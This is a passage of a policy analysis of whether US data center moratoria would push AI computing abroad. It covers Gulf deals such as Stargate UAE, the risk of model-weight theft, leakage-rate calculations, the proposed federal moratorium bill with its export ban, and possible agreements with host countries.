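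Some researchers have proposed that data center operators keep records for governments and help verify what AI companies claim about their use of computing. An American operator could do this from Abu Dhabi as well as from Texas, if the host allowed it. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) point out in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* that American cloud companies have only limited knowledge of how customers use their chips. They wanted the Gulf deals to include regular reports to Washington on chip locations and security, backed by legal guarantees from the host government.

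The host also has a say in which safety rules apply at the site and who may use it. Pilz told Transformer that the more computing a country has outside its borders, the less influence it has over whether people use that computing responsibly. This is especially true when the home government has no other authority over the customers. But a US agency can still summon OpenAI's executives in San Francisco to question them about a training run in Abu Dhabi.

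### Stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. Moving only inference abroad still carries this risk, because a data center needs a copy of the weights to answer requests.

Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at the think tank RAND, told Transformer that companies building abroad should expect it to be "significantly harder to adequately secure model weights". Pilz thought it would be much easier for China to steal models trained in the Gulf, partly because American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft there. Both spoke in late 2024, before the deals that produced Stargate UAE, and neither cited an actual theft.

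Security at a foreign site depends partly on the operator. A company like Amazon can use its own staff, encryption and procedures in Riyadh, but it relies on the host government for police, background checks and protection from that government's own intelligence service. A tenant in someone else's building has less control. Just Security suggested in 2025 that companies might resist sharing a campus because of the risk of commercial espionage. After the US eased its controls on the UAE in July 2026, Just Security warned that model weights there might become harder to protect because the US had given up some of its visibility and legal authority.

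One proposal would place data held at a Gulf site under American jurisdiction. This "data embassy" would reverse the arrangement Gulf governments are considering for their own backup sites abroad. It would settle which court hears a case, but it wouldn't stop a burglar or a bribed technician. A developer can replace lost chips, but it can't make stolen model weights secret again.

### Seizure and shutdown

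A host country that came to see AI as strategically vital could try to seize the chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended dividing the chips among competing companies because they think it would be difficult to nationalize several companies' data centers and combine them into one. In May 2025, they estimated that a Gulf company that acquired the equivalent of more than about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips within two years would be on track to build frontier-scale data centers.

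The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be well below that threshold. At 35,000 Blackwell chips per 100 MW, it would hold about 70,000 chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a GB200, one of the Blackwell products, performs as well as about 2.5 H100s, so the site would equal about 175,000 H100s. The full 1 GW would equal about 875,000, more than twice the threshold. But the largest AI data centers have grown since May 2025, when the largest known one had about 200,000 H100s, so a host would now need to seize more to compete.

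The host would also need people who could use the chips. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated there, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. Many foreign engineers would probably leave after a seizure, and Washington would surely block replacement chips, leaving the host with a large cluster that lost value every year.

Shutting a data center down is much easier than taking it over. State-backed companies supply the UAE's electricity, and a regulator could suspend a license without sending anyone to the site. In the earlier 1 GW example, a month without power would cost the company $500 million in lost equipment value. A shutdown would be a drastic step because the host would lose income and its reputation with investors, but a credible threat of one might be enough.

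### The host's bargaining power

The United States has the stronger position before a campus opens, because the host needs American chips and has few alternatives. Once the chips are running, the host gains some of that advantage. The company has tens of billions of dollars of equipment in the host's territory, and the American threat to withhold future chips takes effect only as the existing ones wear out. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy still call that threat Washington's strongest tool, and wrote in 2025 that American leverage was probably higher than it would be for years to come.

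In TIME's *Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports*, Sam Winter-Levy said that states hosting a large share of American computing could "wield leverage over U.S. foreign policy". The share is tiny for now, because none of the large Gulf campuses is known to be running yet. Losing 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would be a problem for OpenAI but hardly for the United States. The risk would be much greater if a U.S. moratorium pushed several gigawatts there.

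Investment ties also strengthen the host's position. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* says that the Emirati fund MGX joined OpenAI's American Stargate project and formed an AI infrastructure fund with Microsoft and BlackRock that could invest $100 billion. Microsoft also invested $1.5 billion in G42. A company with an Emirati investor and landlord and a stake in an Emirati partner has several reasons to lobby Washington on the UAE's behalf. But the UAE also stands to lose money if its American partners fail.

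The UAE has partners besides the United States, including China. According to Lawfare, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware under its deal with Microsoft. Later, 140 senior Emirati officials visited China to discuss investment, including in emerging technologies. Representatives of Mubadala, which owns part of G42, went with them. The visit shows that Abu Dhabi was still open to working with China, though not that anyone planned to share American technology.

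### American control or offshoring?

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, argued in May 2025 that the United States would keep control over AI data centers that moved abroad. He wrote that Washington would authorize advanced data centers abroad only if they worked with operators and cloud companies it had approved, such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon (The National (2025)). Under the reported framework, four-fifths of the UAE's chips would go to American companies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who were more skeptical of the deals, agreed that an American operator gives Washington more ways to prevent misuse than a Gulf company with sole control would. Soliman further argues that a Gulf computing network aligned with American companies would add to US capacity and compete with China's technology in Africa and South Asia.

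The 2026 rules have weakened Lutnick's argument. The approved list for the UAE now includes G42 and Core42, at least until April 2027, so an approved operator no longer has to be American. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors. That would give the US government authority over the owner, but the land, the power supply and probably much of the staff would still be in the UAE.

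Some US officials have treated the same projects as a loss of American capability. In 2025 an unnamed administration official said the G42 deal could put "the most powerful A.I. training facility in 2029" in the UAE instead of the United States, Just Security reported. That July, some in the White House wanted to look more closely at the deal because they worried about the spread of American technology, according to The National (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal. Senator Chuck Schumer and seven other Democratic senators had already written to the administration asking for safeguards.

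The official's prediction looks less likely now that the campus is behind schedule and may be split among several sites. Control is a bigger concern for a cluster owned by G42 than for one owned by Amazon or Microsoft, because theirs would have American owners, operators and records. But even those companies would depend on a foreign government for power and physical security.

Just Security also warned that if American companies can build in the Gulf, they may push less for faster permits and more power at home, no matter who operates the Gulf sites. It suggested requiring large cloud companies to keep a large share of their chips in the United States, much as the rescinded Biden rule would have done. Without such a requirement, the companies with the most influence over American permitting might fight a moratorium less hard, because they could build elsewhere.

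## Does relocation defeat a slowdown?

Opponents of data center moratoria often say that a halt at home would simply send the computing abroad. If they are right, people who support a moratorium to slow AI would get no slowdown and would have less control over the machines. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Restrictions prevent capacity at home.
2. Companies can get sites, power and chips abroad.
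3. They can do so quickly enough to replace most of what they lost.
4. The capacity abroad serves frontier AI equally well.
5. So restrictions don't slow AI, and only weaken oversight.

Opponents of a slowdown also make a separate argument about competition with China. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, expects Chinese data center capacity to grow from 32 GW at the end of 2025 to more than 60 GW by 2030, and warns that every year of American delay helps Huawei and China's state-backed clusters catch up. But China plans to build that capacity whatever the United States does, so this growth isn't leakage. A halt could reduce the world's computing and still narrow the American lead.

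### How much capacity restrictions prevent

Local opposition has stopped some projects. It blocked or delayed nearly $200 billion worth of American data centers in the first half of 2026, according to Arab News' *AI infrastructure under scrutiny* (2026). In July, the operator QTS abandoned a Virginia campus planned as the world's largest. Sunnucks' *Data center diaspora* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoria could delay up to 45% of planned American data centers.

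Most of these figures describe projects that developers may still build later or in another state. Brookings argues that moratoria won't slow the national momentum behind projects already underway, and that slower construction won't stop demand for computing from growing. Stanislav Kazanov, a consultant quoted by Sunnucks, expects companies to try friendlier states, federal land and campuses with their own power before they go abroad. President Trump has similarly said that West Virginia wants the projects Texas or California might refuse.

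The first premise is therefore weak for a state or county moratorium but much stronger for a national halt, because developers could not avoid it by moving to another state.

### Whether companies can move, and how fast

American companies are interested in foreign sites. The day after the November elections, Alphabet announced a $15 billion data center program in Malaysia. A company can't plan a program of that size overnight, so the timing is weak evidence that Alphabet was reacting to the results. Anthropic says in the filing for its stock market listing that it is looking at sites around the world to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States. Those risks could include storms and grid failures as well as moratoria. Jesse Marks of the Arab Gulf States Institute reports in *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* that Silicon Valley is exploring ways to move some of its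 computing offshore.

Companies also need chips, which they can take abroad only if the US government allows it. The largest American companies can now ship to most host countries without a license. But a Congress willing to halt construction nationwide would probably also be willing to restrict exports, and the main bill for a national halt would do both. So the second premise, which fits today's rules well, may not hold during a halt.

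Speed is the weakest point for a national halt. Rystad expects developers to build 121 GW in the United States from 2027 to 2030, and S&P expects the US and Canada to take 70% of the world's new capacity over roughly the same period. Together, the two forecasts imply about 52 GW for the rest of the world:

121 × 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 52 GW

Lacalle's figures suggest that about 20 GW of this would be in China, which is an unlikely destination for displaced American projects. The remaining countries would build about 32 GW. To replace all the American capacity as well, they would have to build 153 GW, almost five times as much. This estimate is rough because it combines forecasts from different firms and S&P counts Canada with the United States. But even if it is far off, hosts would still fall far short of replacing most of the lost capacity by 2030. Johor, which started with far less experience than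 today's hosts, needed years to replace less than 1 GW.

Opponents have a better case against a longer slowdown. A ten-year halt would give host countries time to build power plants and give companies more reason to pay for them.

### Whether capacity abroad is as useful

Frontier training is the easiest AI work to move, and Kazanov expects it to leave the United States before inference for American users does. A large enough site in Canada or Norway should work as well for training as one in Virginia.

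The foreign sites closest to opening are fairly small, though. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is about a third the size of the six buildings Oracle had delivered at Abilene by September. Gulf sites are also at risk of drone attacks and theft of model weights.

Companies that can replace only some of their planned capacity abroad could partly make up for the shortfall by using a larger share of it for training. Suppose a company planned 10 GW at home, with 3 GW for training and 7 GW for serving users. A halt stops all of it, and the company manages to build only 3 GW abroad. Its leakage rate L, the share of the prevented capacity that it replaces abroad, is 30%. But if it uses all 3 GW for training, its research continues as planned, while its customers get slower or more expensive service.

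This example is a problem for anyone who hopes to slow frontier AI by limiting construction. Arab News cites analysts who say that the largest operators increasingly use new AI capacity to run models rather than train them, so companies could cut back on serving users before they cut training. They would lose money if they did this for long, because serving users pays for the next training run. I expect a halt in construction to slow the spread of AI services sooner than it slows frontier research.

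### What the conclusion requires

The claim that relocation defeats a slowdown assumes that total computing stays about the same and that the home government loses control of the part that moves. The first assumption holds only if the leakage rate is high. The second depends on who owns and runs the new sites, because developer-based rules, which apply to the company or its model, still cover an American company that trains in Norway.

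| | Home rules still reach the company | Control passes to the host |
|---|---|---|
| High L | No slowdown, but oversight mostly survives | The conclusion holds |
| Low L | The slowdown works | The slowdown works, but the part that moves is harder to oversee |

The conclusion therefore holds in only one of the four cases. A national halt without export limits would probably start in the bottom row and move toward the top as hosts built more. Whether it also moved to the right would depend on the hosts, since Microsoft running its own site in Canada is very different from G42 owning a cluster in Abu Dhabi.

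Even a low L has a drawback. If a halt prevents 10 GW of computing from being built in the United States and L is 30%, the world has 7 GW less computing, but the other 3 GW is under a foreign government. Someone mainly worried about the speed of AI development might accept that, while someone mainly worried about stolen weights might not.

### What advocates of slowing AI have asked for

Many people who want to slow AI have made their support conditional on other countries joining in. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) include several examples. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic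 said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

None of these statements calls for a halt to construction. The open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a later statement backed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. If a company moves its data centers abroad, a rule on training is easier to keep applying to it than a rule on construction. The bill's sponsors cite these people in support of their approach, but someone could agree with the letter and still think a construction halt is the wrong policy.

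Skeptics within AI safety have raised the relocation problem too. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that any realistic pause would leave out some countries, and that researchers would move to them. She also warned that hardware would keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance suddenly once the pause ended. A construction halt would limit that effect if chipmakers made fewer chips in response, but not if they kept producing chips and stored them.

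Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want the halt to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). They say their export ban would stop a global race, so they at least anticipated the relocation argument.

### What the federal bill would halt

Sanders introduced S. 4214 in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced H.R. 9442, with the same operative text, in June. Under the bill, a site is an AI data center if it meets either of two tests:

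- It develops or runs AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill doesn't define. This test has no minimum size.
- It can draw more than 20 MW, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses cooling that brings liquid to the hardware.

Connected or adjacent sites under common control count as one, so a developer couldn't avoid the 20 MW threshold by dividing a campus into smaller parcels.

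From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue "the construction or upgrading" of such a site. Work on half-finished buildings would have to stop too, so the halt could prevent much of the 121 GW that Rystad expects.

The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. If companies could still replace old chips with better ones, American computing capacity would keep growing inside existing buildings. If they couldn't, capacity would start to shrink within a few years as chips wore out, and companies would have much more to gain by leaving.

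To end the halt, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses from AI.
- New data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, have the consent of affected communities, receive no subsidies and create union jobs.

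One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Lacalle calls this an open-ended ban, and companies would be wise to plan for one. They might wait out a one-year pause, but an indefinite halt would encourage them to invest in permanent sites abroad.

### How the export ban would work

A border measure stops companies from avoiding a domestic restriction by going abroad. The one in this bill would require the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American halt. The ban would cover chips, servers, networking equipment and storage, and would also apply to shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

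Suppose Microsoft wanted to send servers to a new data center in Norway. The Commerce Department would look at what the servers were for and whether Norway had comparable laws. If Norway didn't, Microsoft couldn't send them, even though Norway is an ally and sending them there requires no license today. The same test would apply to Canada, Germany and the UAE.

No country seems to meet the standard yet. The EU AI Act probably comes closest, but it doesn't require government approval before a company releases a general-purpose model or guarantee workers a share of the profits. The ban would therefore cover nearly every country at first. Nvidia and other hardware makers would lose most of their foreign AI sales, and American cloud companies couldn't send new equipment to many of their own sites abroad. Local companies such as Humain would lose their main supply of chips.

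The change would affect China less, since it already faces strict controls. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. None had shipped by then, and the bill would presumably block them.

An export ban this broad could push L below zero. Suppose a halt prevents 10 GW at home, and hosts would have built 4 GW of their own with American chips. If the ban stops 3 GW of that and no American projects move abroad:

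L = −3 ÷ 10 = −30%

(1 + 0.3) × 10 = 13 GW

World capacity is 13 GW lower, a larger reduction than the halt itself caused. In this case the border measure stops leakage and also slows construction in countries that were never going to host American projects.

Under the clause, a country qualifies to receive chips if it has comparable safety, labor and environmental laws, even if it hasn't halted construction. If Norway passed such laws before Congress did, American companies could send chips there while they still couldn't build at home. The sponsors may want this, since it rewards countries that adopt safeguards. But L would rise again, because capacity would go to hosts that regulate AI more strictly than the United States.

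### Weaknesses of the export ban

The ban couldn't bring back chips that are already abroad. Companies could keep using them, and American developers could rent them over the internet, since renting doesn't move any hardware. Companies could also ship extra chips while Congress debated the bill. All these chips would need replacing within three to six years, so this weakness would fade if the ban lasted.

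Enforcement would be harder than it is now. The Commerce Department already struggles to keep chips from reaching China through Southeast Asia. According to Lau and colleagues, on November 23 it added Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under investigation, and six other companies in the region to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Under the bill, the same officials would have to watch shipments to nearly every country, including allies whose customs services help them today.

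Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia soon, but a worldwide export ban would give it a huge market and give Europe, South Korea and the Gulf states a strong reason to pay for alternatives. The United States could try to block those alternatives under its existing rules on chips made with American technology, but it would need cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands and other allies it had cut off.

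Those allies could also retaliate. AGSI cites a US trade commission finding that imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023. A country cut off from chips could withhold transformers, which the American grid needs even without new data centers. Gulf governments could withdraw their investments in American AI companies. Countries could also challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally forbid export bans but allow exceptions, including for national security.

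A narrower clause would avoid some of these problems. It could exempt replacement parts for existing sites, or let a country keep importing chips at its earlier rate and ban only imports above it. Host countries could then continue their own plans but couldn't absorb displaced American projects, and L would stay near zero without going far below it.

### Trump's threatened tax

President Trump, who opposes moratoria, has proposed a border measure of his own. On November 20 he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries, saying that otherwise "China will take all of them." He gave no rate or start date and admitted that he hadn't yet told his officials. He also said he would not allow a planned data center in Finland, Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*.

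The tax would fall on the companies that current export rules leave free to move, so a large enough tax could keep L low where licenses don't. But companies might easily avoid it by renting space from Khazna or DayOne instead of building data centers themselves. Business Today's *‘Tremendous tax’* also points out that American cloud companies have to keep some data centers abroad to comply with foreign data laws and serve customers quickly.

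Some people in the Gulf see the threat as an opening for local companies. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026), the head of a Saudi cooling company says restrictions on his American competitors would be "fantastic news." If American companies stayed away and local ones took their place, the Gulf would have fewer data centers under American control.

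Combined with state moratoria, a tax would mostly push projects into other states, which is the result Trump wants. But a later administration could combine the same tax with a national halt, leaving companies with almost nowhere to build.

### The bill's prospects

Support for the bill has grown from a low base. The Senate version had no cosponsors in April, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026). The House version began with nine, and Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026) counts 20 by early November, all Democrats. Some of the bill's supporters will soon have more power. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, called for a national moratorium at a press conference on November 17 (Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026)). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the committee that would consider the bill first, has also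 called for one.

Even so, the bill is very unlikely to become law while Trump is president. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has called for a moratorium, but few of his colleagues have. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where Democrats have about 260 seats.

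Many Democrats also seem to prefer smaller steps. At least a dozen have recently proposed or endorsed bills to ban data centers on public lands, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), distinguishes lawmakers who want accountability from those who would stop construction nationally. In November the Senate approved a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, which would make it easier to build in the United States.

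Congress also has a bill that targets developers directly. According to Heffernan, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause every AI system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had issued safety rules. If courts applied it to American companies wherever they trained, moving to Abu Dhabi wouldn't exempt them. The bill has had no hearing either.

The parts of the export clause aimed at China are more likely to become law than the rest. Leaders of both parties in the House want chip restrictions in the annual defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Those proposals wouldn't stop an American company from moving its chips to Canada.

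### Four policies compared

The next table compares four ways to restrict construction. The leakage rates are illustrations, not forecasts. The calculations for the national policies start from the estimates above of new capacity from 2027 to 2030, which are 121 GW in the United States and 32 GW in possible host countries. Each range depends on how the host countries respond.

| Policy | Assumptions | L | World shortfall | Effect on oversight |
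|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local moratorium | One state blocks 1 GW; other states take 0.8 GW and hosts take 0.05–0.2 GW | 25–100% | 0–0.15 GW | Little change, since most projects stay in the US |
| National halt | Hosts build 25–150% more than planned | 7–40% | 73–113 GW | Weaker for the 8–48 GW that moves, especially at sites that host companies own |
| National halt with export ban | From a strict ban that stops 24 GW of the hosts' own plans to a leaky one that lets them add 12 GW | −20% to 10% | 109–145 GW | Fewer new sites abroad, but less cooperation from hosts and more smuggling |
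| Agreement with the main hosts | Hosts with half of the 32 GW also halt; the others build 25–150% more than planned | 3–18% | 113–133 GW | Could improve, if hosts allow inspections |

A local moratorium can matter least even if it has the highest leakage rate, because most of the blocked capacity moves to other states and the country loses only 0.2 GW. Host countries can easily replace some or all of that.

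The agreement achieves roughly as much as the export ban in this example, without cutting off allies. It would be much harder to negotiate, because each host would gain by staying out while the others stopped. The United States would also need a way to check that members weren't building in secret. Large data centers are hard to hide, because they need gigawatts of power and give off heat that satellites can detect, but checking what happens inside them would take inspections.

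An agreement could also let hosts build as much as they like, provided they admit American inspectors, report who uses the chips and apply common safety rules. L could then be high, but the home government would lose much less control. People who worry more about unsafe AI than about fast AI might prefer this version, and hosts would be far more likely to sign it.

### Canada and the Nordic countries as partners

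Canada and the Nordic countries would probably be easier partners in an oversight agreement than the Gulf states. They are American allies with independent courts, and the EU AI Act already applies in Denmark, Sweden and Finland. Inspectors and auditors could work there without depending on a ruling family that also controls the main AI company. Local residents may also object to very large data centers, which would make it easier for their governments to accept a limit. Their cooperation would matter a great deal, because Canada is the largest host in Qu and colleagues' model of the cheapest sites and Norway ranks near the top.

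Washington has less immediate leverage over countries such as Canada and Norway, however, because companies can already send chips there without a license. Requiring one would be a hostile act toward an ally. Trump's comments about Finland show how quickly data centers could cause a dispute even with a friendly government.

The Gulf states have more reason to refuse a limit on construction, since AI is central to their plans for life after oil. But they depend on decisions that Washington makes regularly. G42's license-free access to chips runs out in April 2027, and a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep it without restructuring the company. Washington could ask for inspections or user reports in return for extending that access. In November the UAE was one of nine American partners that promised to safeguard sensitive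 AI technology, according to The National. Agreeing to build less would be a much bigger concession for the UAE than that security promise.

If only Canada and the Nordic countries agreed to stop accepting displaced projects, companies would look at the next best sites, some of which are in the Gulf and Malaysia. The United States could start with an agreement with its northern allies and use license conditions to limit projects elsewhere. Saudi Arabia and Qatar already need licenses for every large purchase, so the United States could cap those purchases without a new treaty. For the UAE and Malaysia, it would first have to end the current exemptions for American companies.
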